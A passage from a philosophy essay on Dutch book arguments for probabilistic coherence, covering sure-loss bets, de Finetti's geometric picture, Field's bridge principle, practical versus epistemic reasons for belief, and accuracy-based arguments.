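| −0.10 in rain | Sells a $1 bet on rain for −$0.10 | −$1.10 | −$0.10 |
| 0.90 in "rain or no rain" | Sells a $1 bet on it for $0.90 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| 1.10 in "rain or no rain" | Buys a $1 bet on it for $1.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

A Dutch book against someone whose credences violate additivity takes three bets. In the textbook's example, a person has credences of 0.4 and 0.2 in two incompatible claims and 0.5 in the claim that one or the other is true. Suppose the two claims are that Juniper will win a horse race and that Marlow will, with dead heats ruled out. The bookie sells the person a $1 bet on each horse and buys from them a $1 bet on "Juniper or Marlow".

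| Winner | Bet on Juniper, bought for $0.40 | Bet on Marlow, bought for $0.20 | Bet on either, sold for $0.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | +$0.60 | −$0.20 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Marlow | −$0.40 | +$0.80 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Another horse | −$0.40 | −$0.20 | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |

Someone who holds both single bets receives $1 if either horse wins. So the person has in effect bought a bet on "Juniper or Marlow" for 60 cents and sold it back for 50. If their credence in "Juniper or Marlow" were 0.7, more than the sum of the other two, the bookie would sell them the combined bet and buy the two single bets from them, and they would again lose 10 cents.

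None of these bets looks bad on its own, since each has an expected value of zero by the person's own credences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. For the bet on Juniper, that is 0.4 × $0.60 − 0.6 × $0.40 = $0. The guaranteed loss appears only when the bets are combined, so the argument depends on the assumption that someone who finds each price acceptable will also accept the whole set for the sum of the prices. Some philosophers dispute this assumption.

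A bookie with a Dutch book can know nothing about horses and still be sure of a profit, whichever horse wins. Someone who knows that a restaurant is closed can also make money by selling an uninformed customer a bet that it is open, but the customer would have won if the restaurant had been open.

### Why coherent credences are safe

The Dutch book theorem alone would be a poor reason to obey the axioms, because obeying them might not prevent a sure loss. Hájek compares it to warning people that they will eventually die if they break a rule, when people who keep the rule will die too.

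In 1955, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that if credences satisfy the axioms, no Dutch book exists at the corresponding prices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* outlines a short proof. A coherent person accepts a bet only if its expected payoff, minus the price, is zero or more. The expected total from several bets is the sum of their separate expectations, so it is also zero or more. If every possible outcome were a loss, the expected total would be negative, so at least one possible outcome is not a loss.

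The converse theorem fails if normalization covers only tautologies. Someone could then satisfy the axioms with a credence of 0.9 in the theorem about even numbers, sell a $1 bet on it for 90 cents and be certain to lose 10 cents. The encyclopedia's example is the claim that nothing is both red and green all over, which is necessarily true but not a truth of logic. Extending normalization to all necessary truths removes these counterexamples. Kemeny and Lehman also limited the bookie to a finite number of bets.

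### Points in a triangle

De Finetti found a way to picture coherence that proves the theorem and its converse together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* explains the general case, but two claims are enough to show how it works.

Let A be the claim that all of Euclid's axioms are true, and B the Pythagorean theorem. A credence a in A and a credence b in B together give a point (a, b) in the unit square. Each corner stands for a combination of truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Euclid's proof rules out the corner (1, 0), where the axioms are true and the theorem is false. The other three corners, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), form a triangle.

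Credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the corners that remain possible, which means that their point lies in the triangle. The weights are the person's credences in the separate possibilities. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 that both claims are true, 0.2 that only the theorem is, and 0.3 that neither is. Then

0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 0) = (0.5, 0.7).

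Now take someone at (0.7, 0.4), who is more confident of the axioms than of the theorem. This point is outside the triangle, and the nearest point inside it is (0.55, 0.55). Compared with that point, the person's credence in A is 0.15 too high and their credence in B is 0.15 too low. The bookie can use these differences to choose the bets, selling the person a bet on A and buying a bet of the same size on B from them. With $1 bets, the person pays 70 cents for the bet on A and receives 40 cents for the bet on B. They lose 30 cents if both claims are true or both are false, and $1.30 if only B is true.

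The same recipe works for any number of claims. Write c for the person's credences, w for a possible corner and S for the stakes, with a negative stake for a bet that the person sells. The person's net result at w is

S · (w − c),

where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up". If c is outside the set of coherent points, let c* be the nearest point in the set and choose S = c − c*. The set has no dents, so every corner lies on the far side of c* from c, or level with c*. The person therefore loses at least S · S at every corner, and this is positive. If c is inside the set, average the results S · (w − c), using the weights that produce c from the corners. The average is S · (c − c) = 0, whatever the stakes, so the results cannot all be losses.

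*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) adds that each flat side of the set corresponds to an inequality, and that anyone whose credences violate it can be exploited with a particular bet. The sloping side of the triangle corresponds to the rule that a cannot exceed b, and the bookie's bets on A and B exploit a violation of that rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the same pair of bets to test language models. It treats the result as yes or no, because a bookie can make any sure loss as large as they like by raising the stakes.

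If we treat Hobbes's outright beliefs as certainties, he is at (1, 0), the corner that the proof removed. He pays $1 for a $1 bet on the axioms and gives away a $1 bet on the theorem. He loses $1 if both are true or both are false, and $2 if only the theorem is true.

All-or-nothing believers are therefore a special case. When every credence is 0 or 1, a point is coherent only if it is one of the possible corners, so the claims the person is certain of could all be true while the ones they reject are all false. Mundici (2021) proves that de Finetti's coherence generalises logical consistency in this sense. The Italian term for logical consistency, *coerenza logica*, makes the connection easier to see.

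### A sure loss from modus ponens

People who have doubts can also be guaranteed to lose money. Suppose a traveller's friend Ann is coming by train. Let P be the claim that her train leaves on time, and Q the claim that she arrives by six. The traveller has a credence of 0.9 in P, 0.9 in "if P, then Q" and only 0.4 in Q. Here "if P, then Q" means "P is false or Q is true", so McGee's election example doesn't apply.

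The bookie sells her $1 bets on P and on "if P, then Q" for 90 cents each, and buys a $1 bet on Q from her for 40 cents. She has paid out $1.80 and taken in 40 cents, so she starts $1.40 down.

| P | Q | Her bet on P pays | Her bet on "if P, then Q" pays | She owes on Q | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $1 | $1 | $1 | −$0.40 |
| True | False | $1 | $0 | $0 | −$0.40 |
| False | True | $0 | $1 | $1 | −$1.40 |
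| False | False | $0 | $1 | $0 | −$0.40 |

Selling the bet on Q for 40 cents is equivalent to buying a bet on not-Q for 60 cents. So the traveller has in effect spent $2.40 on bets on three claims: P, "if P, then Q" and not-Q. The argument is valid, so these three claims cannot all be true. At most two of her bets can pay, so she gets back at most $2.

### How much confidence must reach the conclusion?

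The same kind of betting scheme works for any valid argument. Suppose a person has credences p₁, …, pₙ in the n premises and q in the conclusion. The bookie sells the person a $1 bet on each premise and buys one from them on the conclusion, so the person pays a net p₁ + … + pₙ − q dollars.

If all the premises are true, the conclusion is true as well, so the person collects n dollars and pays out one. If any premise is false, they collect at most n − 1 dollars. Either way they end up with no more than n − 1 dollars to set against what they spent, and lose at least

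p₁ + … + pₙ − q − (n − 1).

A sure loss follows whenever this is positive. To avoid it, the person needs

q ≥ p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1).

The traveller's credence in Q must be at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If there is only one premise, the conclusion must be at least as credible as that premise, and this limit is the sloping side of the triangle. A logical truth, which needs no premises, must have a credence of 1.

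One can also derive the bound without mentioning bets. Vickers (2022), in *Logic, Probability, and Coherence*, uses a theorem of de Finetti's that the expected number of truths in a finite set of claims is the sum of their probabilities. The premises of a valid argument and the denial of its conclusion make n + 1 claims, of which at most n can be true. The expected number of truths therefore cannot exceed n, so

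p₁ + … + pₙ + (1 − q) ≤ n,

and rearranging this gives the bound. For the traveller, the sum on the left is 2.4, though only two of the claims can be true.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, states the bound in terms of doubt, which is 1 minus the credence. Doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises, a condition the aardvark author satisfied. Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with first recognising its importance. In her story, a student called John reads that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He meets Bright hurrying away, concludes that Dullard will be lecturing and goes to the pub. A friend objects that logic is useless when the premises are uncertain. But if John is 99 per cent sure of each premise, he should be at least 98 per cent sure of the conclusion.

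Another student in the story demonstrates the rule for two premises with a matchbox. The box is 1 unit long, and the broken matches are 0.9 and 0.8 units long. If she puts both in lengthwise, they must overlap by at least 0.7 units, because their total length is 1.7 units. The lengths of the matches stand for credences in two claims, and the overlap stands for the credence that both are true.

The rule doesn't apply to invalid arguments. Edgington imagines someone who is 90 per cent confident that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80 per cent confident that John will get a higher mark than Sue. They should be at least 70 per cent confident that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. In a tennis competition, someone similarly confident that Mary will beat John and that John will beat Sue needn't be at all confident that Mary will beat Sue. Sue might beat Mary even if both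 predictions are right, so a bookie can't guarantee a profit.

The American philosopher Patrick Suppes turned this contrast into a theorem for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". An argument is valid if and only if every coherent set of credences obeys the bound. The bookie's bets have already shown the "only if" part. For the "if" part, if an argument is invalid, then in some possible case its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Someone certain of that case would be coherent but would break the bound, with no doubt about the premises and complete doubt about the conclusion. *Suppes' Theorem For Probability Logic* (Doty 2023) gives a computer-checked proof.

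### Field's bridge principle

A rule that links validity to credences can serve as a bridge principle, and Field (2009), in *What is the Normative Role of Logic?*, uses this one. He first considers a simpler rule, that people should be at least as confident of the conclusion as they are that all the premises are true. One problem is that this rule allows someone with a credence of 0.95 in each of two claims to have a very low credence in their conjunction. People also often have no credence in a conjunction, and then the simpler rule sets no minimum credence for the conclusion. The traveller may never have considered how likely it is that both of her premises are true, but the bound can be calculated from her separate credences alone.

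Field's principle is that if premises obviously entail a conclusion, a person ought to keep their credence in the conclusion at or above the bound whenever those claims are in question. He restricts it to obvious entailments because people can reasonably miss the others. Field says any rational person would have thought that a continuous curve could not fill a square before the mathematician Giuseppe Peano found one that does. That belief was inconsistent with the standard assumptions about sets, but nobody could have been expected to notice.

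In Field's view, what counts as obvious depends on who is being assessed and who is assessing them. He also offers a version that is less open to dispute, which applies the bound only to single steps that use a rule from a fixed list. In a long proof, a person is at first obliged to take only the first step, and must take each later step once they have taken the one before. This version applies to Hobbes because he has followed every step. If he is certain of the axioms, he has no doubts that could add up over the proof, so the bound at the last step requires him to be certain of the theorem or to become less certain of something earlier.

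Field's principle also applies to the Tortoise, even though the Tortoise may have no credence in Z for a bookie to exploit. Z is in question, and the Tortoise grants that Z follows from the premises. So the principle requires it to become certain of Z or less certain of a premise, and it does neither.

The principle demands nothing of the aardvark author, whose 300 claims give a bound of 300 × 0.99 − 299 = −2.

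### Which price should change?

The traveller can stop the sure loss by raising her credence in Q to 0.8. She can also keep it at 0.4 and lower her credence in both premises to 0.7, since 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. In each case, her new credences are a weighted average of the four possible cases:

| Case | Weight after raising Q to 0.8 | Weight after lowering both premises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| P true, Q true | 0.8 | 0.4 |
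| P true, Q false | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| P false, Q true | 0 | 0 |
| P false, Q false | 0.1 | 0.3 |

By the converse theorem, no bookie can now be sure of a profit. At either new set of prices, the original three bets cost the bettor $1.00 instead of $1.40. She breaks even in three of the four cases and loses $1 in the fourth, where P is false and Q is true.

The deal is still odd because she can lose but can't win. It seems fair to her only because she gives no credence to the case where she loses. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states the converse theorem in a form that would rule out such bets, but that form holds only for people who give some credence to every possible case. If the traveller raised her credence in Q to 0.85 instead, keeping the premises at 0.9, she would win 5 cents in three cases and lose 95 cents in the fourth. But she shouldn't raise it above 0.9, because "P is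 false or Q is true" follows from Q and so must be at least as credible as Q.

Which repair is smallest depends on how distance between credences is measured. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bookie can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. The traveller's three $1 bets guarantee the bookie 40 cents, or about 13 cents per dollar. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a short proof of a known result that this profit per dollar equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, if distance means the largest change to any single credence. The traveller would reach those credences by lowering confidence in each premise to about 0.77 and raising confidence in Q to about 0.53.

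But this is only the smallest change, and she may have no reason to make it. If she has just heard that the train left on time, her credence in P should go up. If Ann has phoned to say that she will be late, her credence in Q should stay low, and she should probably doubt the conditional instead. Lowering her credence in the conditional to 0.5, without changing the other two credences, also removes the sure loss. None of this information affects the bookie's calculation, which uses only her three credences and the argument's validity.

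Hobbes has a similar choice. He can get from (1, 0) into the triangle by accepting the theorem, which moves him to (1, 1), or by denying that the axioms are all true, which moves him to (0, 0). The nearest point in the triangle is (0.5, 0.5), where he would be undecided about both.

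## Is the risk of loss a reason to change a belief?

The gambler has shown that Hobbes will lose money at his present prices. Hobbes could reply that he was asking about triangles, not money. Whether that reply is fair depends on how holding a belief leads to a loss.

### Two ways for a belief to be costly

Suppose an engineer has to add loads of 17 and 25 tonnes. She calculates the total as 32 and designs a bridge that can carry 35, so the bridge collapses the first time both loads are on it. Her belief led to this loss because it was false; if the loads had really totalled 32 tonnes, the bridge would have held.

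Now suppose that she correctly believes the total is 42, but her employer has told a client that it is 32 and fires anyone who believes otherwise. She loses her job for her belief, and she would have lost it even if the belief had been false. Threats and bribes work this way, since they penalize or reward a belief whether or not it is true.

An inspector who hears that the bridge fell has reason to suspect the engineer's arithmetic, but hearing only that she lost her job would tell the inspector something about her employer and nothing about the loads.

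Even when a belief leads to loss because it is false, the size of the loss doesn't show which belief is false. Before the bridge is built, the danger of a collapse gives the engineer an excellent reason to check her addition, and perhaps to build a stronger bridge than she thinks she needs. But it gives her no reason to think that the total is 42 rather than 32, which she can find out only by adding the numbers again.

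Bets are more like the bridge than the employer, because a bet on the Pythagorean theorem pays according to whether the theorem is true. But Hobbes loses on the bookie's bets in every case, so, as the sceptic said, his loss is no evidence for or against the theorem. Even if the loss gives him a reason to change his mind, it doesn't show him which of his beliefs is false.

### A million dollars for blue grass

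An epistemic reason for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, and a practical reason bears on whether holding it would be useful. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi draws a similar distinction between "constitutive" and "extrinsic" reasons. The blog post *Constitutive and Extrinsic Reasons* (2005) illustrates it with an offer of a million dollars to believe that grass is blue. The offer is an extrinsic reason because it has no bearing on whether grass is blue.

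Many philosophers call such an offer the wrong kind of reason for a belief. Nobody can sensibly reason, "I would get a million dollars for believing that grass is blue, so grass is blue." A person who wanted the money would have a good reason to hire a hypnotist to instill the belief, but hiring a hypnotist is an action. Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence makes a belief rational, can therefore say that the offer justifies trying to acquire the belief but not the belief itself.

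On this view, the engineer's employer has given her a reason to keep quiet, look for another job, or even visit the hypnotist, but no reason to doubt that 17 + 25 = 42.

### James and Rinard

The American philosopher William James thought that evidentialists were too strict. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), he replied to the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James argued that people may let their hopes decide when they can't avoid choosing, the choice matters a great deal, both options seem believable to them, and the evidence can't settle the question. He also pointed out that a belief can help make itself true. For example, people who trust that a new acquaintance likes them are more likely to make a friend.

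James's permission doesn't apply to Hobbes, because evidence can settle whether the theorem is true. Hobbes has just read a proof of it and found nothing wrong with the proof.

In *No Exception for Belief* (2017), the philosopher Susanna Rinard defends the much more radical view that it can be rational to believe something against strong evidence if the belief would make you happier. She imagines a birthday present consisting of a book and a machine. According to the book, people are happier if they spend time in nature, listen to music and believe in an afterlife. The machine has a button for each. One sends you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, another plays a favourite album, and the last makes you believe in an afterlife, although your evidence is strongly against it. Most people would say that it is rational to be in the rainforest or listen to the album but would deny, against Rinard,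 that it can be rational to have the belief.

Her principle, Equal Treatment, is that beliefs should be judged rational by the same standard as actions, such as wearing a raincoat. If people should wear a raincoat when doing so has the highest expected value, they should choose beliefs the same way. She expects this standard to favour following the evidence nearly always, because true beliefs are useful. For example, people who want to attend a talk need to know when and where it is. But she compares always following the evidence to always singing in key, which is normally a good policy for a singer, but not when a tyrant threatens to torture the singer for it.

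Her most persuasive cases are more ordinary. A patient may know that she is more likely to survive an illness if she believes she will. About half of marriages may end in divorce, yet it seems reasonable for a couple who know this to promise sincerely to stay together. Perhaps they can't do so without believing that they will. The patient's case resembles James's friendship, since her belief improves her chances. But if optimism raises her chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent, her evidence still doesn't support the belief that she will survive.

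Rinard accepts what her view implies about logic. She thinks it could be rational for one person to believe a contradiction, or to violate modus ponens, if a trustworthy and powerful being promised everyone endless bliss in return.

Evidentialists often reply that "rational" has two senses, and that the belief would be practically rational but epistemically irrational. Rinard objects that nobody could then aim to be rational in every sense, because that would require both holding the belief and not holding it. This objection seems weak. A parent who lets a child win at chess has good reasons for making bad moves, but those reasons don't make the moves good chess. In *Equal Treatment for Belief*, Rinard also argues against separating what one should believe from what one should get oneself to believe. In her view, "What should I believe?" has the same kind of answer as "What should I do?"

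In *Evidentialism Doesn’t Make an Exception for Belief*, Singh objects to her choice of comparisons. Wearing a raincoat, playing music and mowing the lawn are all actions, so practical considerations decide whether they are rational. Belief is more like fear or regret. A dog's tendency to bite is a reason to fear it, but an offer of money to fear a kitten doesn't make the kitten dangerous. Regretting a cruel remark can be rational even if the regret does no good.

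Intentions may work in the same way. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers someone a fortune if they intend tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. They get the money whether or not they drink it. They have a strong reason to want the intention, but it is hard to see how they could form it, because they will have no reason to drink once they have the money.

Singh undermines Rinard's claim that evidentialists need a special rule for belief, since they can apply to belief the rule that many people already apply to other attitudes, such as fear and regret. He doesn't prove that practical reasons for belief are impossible, because Rinard could reply that we should judge fear and regret by their consequences too.

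The betting argument faces a problem whichever side of this debate is right. If practical reasons have no bearing on what to believe, the threat of losing money to the bookie gives Hobbes no reason to accept the theorem. If they do, a rich patron could offer Hobbes $100 to go on calling the theorem impossible. The bets would cost him only $1 or $2, so he would make money by refusing to accept it.

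Patrick Maher used such an offer to argue against a rule for updating credences on evidence. In his example, a superior being promises eternal bliss to someone who breaks the rule by coming to believe that pigs can fly. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, replies that the example doesn't count against the rule as a standard for belief, since one could construct a similar case against modus ponens. Rinard would agree that the cases are parallel but draw the opposite lesson. Someone who agrees with Christensen can still use Dutch books, but will have to explain why losing money to a bookie is relevant to what it is rational to believe if the patron's money isn't.

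### Refusing to bet

Such a loss is also rather unlikely. The blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018) quotes David Lewis's remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". Few people know a stranger's credences well enough to exploit them, and those who do usually aren't in the business of taking bets.

Ramsey's partial answer was that people are in a sense betting all their lives, because anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. This is good reason to think that credences affect what people gain and lose. But no one at the station chooses the traveller's bets to exploit her inconsistencies, and without such an opponent she may never suffer a sure loss.

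Even someone who meets a bookie can decline to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it doesn't help to insist that people always take bets that look fair to them, because they don't. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter therefore began with a situation where the person must post prices and accept bets at them, and an opponent decides the size and direction of each bet.

In that situation, her price can still differ from her credence. Suppose she knows that a complicated formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but only her opponent knows which. A credence of 0.5 seems sensible. If she posts a price of 50 cents for a $1 bet on the formula, she is certain to lose 50 cents, because her opponent will take the winning side. If she posts $1, she loses nothing if the formula is true and $1 if it is false. She may well prefer an even chance of losing nothing, but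 that preference gives her no reason to become certain that the formula is true.

People also don't value money only by the amount. In an example from the encyclopedia, a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets for a chance to win enough for a newspaper, but he would be foolish to take both and risk having to walk home. The Dutch book against the credences about Juniper and Marlow, which violated additivity, needs three bets, so the bookie can't assume that someone who would accept each bet alone will accept all three.

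De Finetti tried to limit the effect of wealth by keeping the stakes small. But Ramsey noticed that people may not bother with trifles, so a bet can be too small to reveal what they think. Philosophers can instead state the payoffs in units of utility, a measure of how much a person values each outcome. This removes the bus fare from the example. However, they have to assume that the utilities of separate bets add up, and people can't hand over units of utility as they can money.

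These objections refute the claim that incoherent people will lose money, but being exploitable may still be a defect. A house with no lock is badly protected even if no burglar ever comes. This comparison would support the gambler only if incoherence had no benefit that offset the vulnerability.

### A sure gain

If someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't, a bookie can sell her two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather, so she loses 20 cents. If she sells both bets at that price instead, she is sure to gain 20 cents.

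Hájek (2008), in *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, contends that the usual Dutch book argument is invalid. It moves from the Dutch book theorem to the conclusion that rational people have coherent credences. But an equally good theorem has "gain" in place of "loss", and Hájek calls the winning set of bets a Czech book. If the original argument were valid, the same reasoning from this second theorem should show that rational people have incoherent credences.

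The converse theorem doesn't break the tie, because coherent people have no prospect of sure gains at their fair prices either.

Hájek repairs the argument by considering every bet that a person finds fair or favourable. Someone who thinks 50 cents is a fair price for a bet should also be glad to buy it for 40. Suppose a coherent person has a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and somebody offers her a bet on each for 40 cents, where the winning bet pays $1. She pays 80 cents for the two bets and collects $1 whether or not it rains, so she too has a sure gain of 20 cents. The table shows how including favourable bets removes the symmetry.

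| Credences | Bets allowed | Can a set guarantee a loss? | Can a set guarantee a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | Fair only | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent | Fair only | No | No |
| Incoherent | Fair or favourable | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent | Fair or favourable | No | Yes |

With the wider choice, incoherent people face a danger that coherent people don't, with no special opportunity to make up for it. The person with credences of 0.5 would also sell both bets at 60 cents, and so could make the same 20 cents as the incoherent person.

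This repairs the logic of the argument but doesn't make losses more likely. Someone who had to post prices among Czech bookies, who always took the losing side, might do well to make those prices incoherent.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a credence of 0.6 implies a price of 60 cents. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, imagine a friend who rejects it. The friend is happy to bet on almost anything and even agrees that several fair bets make a fair set. But he sets his price q for a $1 bet on A so that his gain and loss balance when he weights them by his own credences:

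P(A) × (1 − q) − P(not-A) × q = 0, so q = P(A) / (P(A) + P(not-A)).

If the two credences add up to 1, this gives the usual price. If both are 0.6, it gives 0.6/1.2, or 50 cents. By his own credences, he would expect to lose 12 cents if he bought the bet on rain for 60 cents (0.6 × $0.40 − 0.6 × $0.60 = −$0.12). So he will refuse the 60-cent bets, and the bookie can't exploit him at 50 cents.

This method doesn't protect everyone from a sure loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/3 that each horse in a three-horse race will win, but only 1/2 that the winner will be one of any given pair. The formula gives a price of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5 for each horse, so bets on all three cost $1.20 and pay $1. Wroński and Godziszewski prove that a person avoids a sure loss exactly when the formula's prices obey the laws of probability. Avoiding a sure loss doesn't show that someone's credences are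 sensible, since one set of credences that does so includes a credence of −3 in a tautology.

### What the bets may reveal

Many defenders of the Dutch book argument treat the loss as a vivid sign that something is already wrong with the person, not as the problem itself. This would explain why the patron's $100 makes no difference.

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms finds this idea in Ramsey and de Finetti. He treats the laws of probability as conditions for "the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". A bet that pays $1 if it rains and a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't together guarantee $1. The person with a credence of 0.6 in each outcome will pay $1.20 for the two bets if she considers them one at a time, but only $1 if someone describes them as a guaranteed dollar. Her valuation depends on the description, and this would be a fault even if nobody ever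 offered her the bets.

But she has contradicted herself only if valuing each bet at 60 cents commits her to paying $1.20 for both. The man with the bus fare shows that people can reject this kind of addition. According to the encyclopedia, some people are also incoherent without valuing the same thing in two different ways. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may have a credence of 0.9 in it and consistently value a bet that pays $1 if it is true at 90 cents.

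Christensen's more basic objection is that Skyrms finds the fault in a person's preferences and not in their beliefs. Creatures who wanted nothing could still have beliefs about the world. If they thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", something would be wrong with their beliefs, though they would have no preferences that could conflict.

One could answer that having a credence partly consists in having certain preferences. Christensen replies that if a credence partly consists in its links to other states of mind, these should include links to other credences. Being confident of rain would then partly consist in being at least as confident of "rain or snow", and nobody could violate the laws of probability. Anyone who thinks people can violate them has to allow that a credence can exist without the states of mind it is usually linked to, including preferences about bets.

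Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who wrote a textbook on Bayesian reasoning, connect credences with judgements of fairness instead. In their account, someone with a credence of 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1, whether or not they would ever take it. Bets that together guarantee a loss cannot all be fair, so a person with incoherent credences makes claims about fairness that cannot all be true. This looks like ordinary inconsistency. But a child can be fairly confident of rain without having any idea of a fair bet, and the woman who didn't know whether the formula was a logical truth could have a credence of 0.5 while knowing that 50 cents is not a fair price for a bet on it.

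Christensen weakens the connection again. He says only that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, meaning that it would justify a person in judging them fair, other things being equal. If a bookie could exploit those odds without knowing anything about the world, something is wrong with the odds, and so with the beliefs that justify them. He thinks this argument shows that the laws of probability fit well with intuitions people have before they learn any probability theory, though he doesn't claim it is conclusive.

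The bus fare example is a problem for this argument too, because beliefs might justify each of two bets without justifying both. In a 2004 book, Christensen therefore limited the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. He argued that incoherent credences are defective in a simple agent, and that the same credences must be defective in anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the simple agent's problem comes from a combination of beliefs and preferences, so the beliefs alone may not be to blame.

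*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* tries to answer this objection by imagining that each incoherent person has a twin with the same credences who cares only about the money from the bet she is currently considering. The twin accepts each bet in a Dutch book and suffers a loss she could have avoided. Her desires are odd but not irrational, and she always chooses what she expects to bring the most money, so her credences must be at fault. Whether credences are reasonable shouldn't depend on what a person wants, so the original person's credences are unreasonable too.

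The blog's author admits being uneasy about one step. The twin doesn't care about her total winnings, so an overall loss doesn't obviously count against her. If she did care about the total, she could refuse the last bet when she saw that the bets were adding up to a loss.

None of these versions would persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. That person can reject the link between credences and prices, or the assumption that a set of individually fair bets is itself fair. For people who accept both, the bets make the conflict between the credences easy to see, but the risk of losing money to a bookie is not the reason to resolve it.

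### Accuracy without bets

Another approach measures how close credences come to the truth, without using bets. True claims have the value 1 and false claims the value 0. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the value of its claim, and a lower score is better.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
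| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

The person with credences of 0.6 would be closer to the truth with credences of 0.5, whatever the weather. More generally, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones score better in every possible case, and no coherent credences can be beaten in this way. In 1998, the American philosopher James Joyce used a result of this kind to defend the laws of probability without appealing to practical benefits.

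De Finetti's picture of credences as points explains why. Here the coherent points lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The nearest of them to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). The line from one point to the other meets the coherent line at a right angle, so by the Pythagorean theorem

0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02,

where 0.02 is the squared distance between the two points. Hobbes might not enjoy this argument.

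It doesn't show that he should accept the theorem either. With credence 1 in the axioms and 0 in the theorem, he scores 1 if both are true, 1 if neither is, and 2 if only the theorem is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.5 in all three cases. Accepting the theorem outright would score 0 if both were true but 2 if neither was, which is worse than the 1 he scores now. His beliefs are further from the truth than they need to be, but several different changes would fix that.

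The loss in this argument comes from falsehood, as it did with the bridge, so inaccuracy seems to be the right kind of reason. But accuracy gained through a belief's effects shouldn't count. Suppose a foundation will fund research that leads to dozens of discoveries if the scientist believes one falsehood. Accepting the offer might make her beliefs more accurate overall, but that is no evidence for the falsehood. The accuracy argument avoids this problem because it compares different credences about the same facts and ignores whatever those credences might cause.

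The argument depends on how one measures inaccuracy. If the errors were not squared, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as credences of 0.5 and 0.5. The incoherent person would then gain no accuracy by changing from the first pair to the second.

Defenders of squaring have a good reason to reject the simpler measure. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open would expect an average error of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Still judging by that credence, she would expect an error of only 0.25 if she became certain that it was open. The simpler measure therefore gives her an incentive to become certain without any new evidence. With squared errors, she expects 0.1875 if she stays at 0.75 and 0.25 if she becomes certain, so she has no such incentive. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences always expects their own credences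 to score better than any others.

Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, explains that strict propriety is enough for the general result if the measure is also continuous, so that small changes in coherent credences never make the score jump. But he thinks a committed opponent can resist. An opponent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 might value a set of bets by its total payoffs, using a method Pruss describes. They would pay 60 cents for either bet but, having bought one, at most 40 cents for the other, so the bookie can't sell them both bets for $1.20.

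The opponent can then ask why propriety should protect only coherent credences. If a measure should not make a rational person abandon a credence of 0.75 without new evidence, it should not make one abandon credences of 0.6 and 0.6 either. The opponent thinks those credences are rational and will therefore reject the squared measure. Pruss shows that no measure can both protect such credences in this way and give every incoherent set a coherent alternative that always scores better. The opponent could also conclude that scores are a poor way to judge credences.

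Pruss concludes that current accuracy arguments give the laws of probability some support, but not much. That verdict seems fair when the arguments are aimed at someone who starts by rejecting those laws. It is harder to sympathise with an opponent who accepts squared error as a good measure of distance from the truth and still prefers the worse score. Both the scores and the bets depend on the assumption that exactly one of "it will rain" and "it won't rain" is true, and some logicians would not accept this for every claim and its denial.

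## What if the dispute is about logic itself?

A person who pays 60 cents each for a bet on rain and a bet on no rain loses money because exactly one of them pays. Most people take for granted that one must pay, but some logicians don't accept excluded middle, the principle that every claim of the form "φ or not φ" is true. Some proofs depend on that principle.

One such proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. (A rational number is a ratio of two whole numbers, and √2 isn't one.) Let r be √2 raised to the power √2. If r is rational, it is an example. If r is irrational, raise it to the power √2:

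r^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2.

Since 2 is rational, r and √2 provide an example instead. Either way, there is one.

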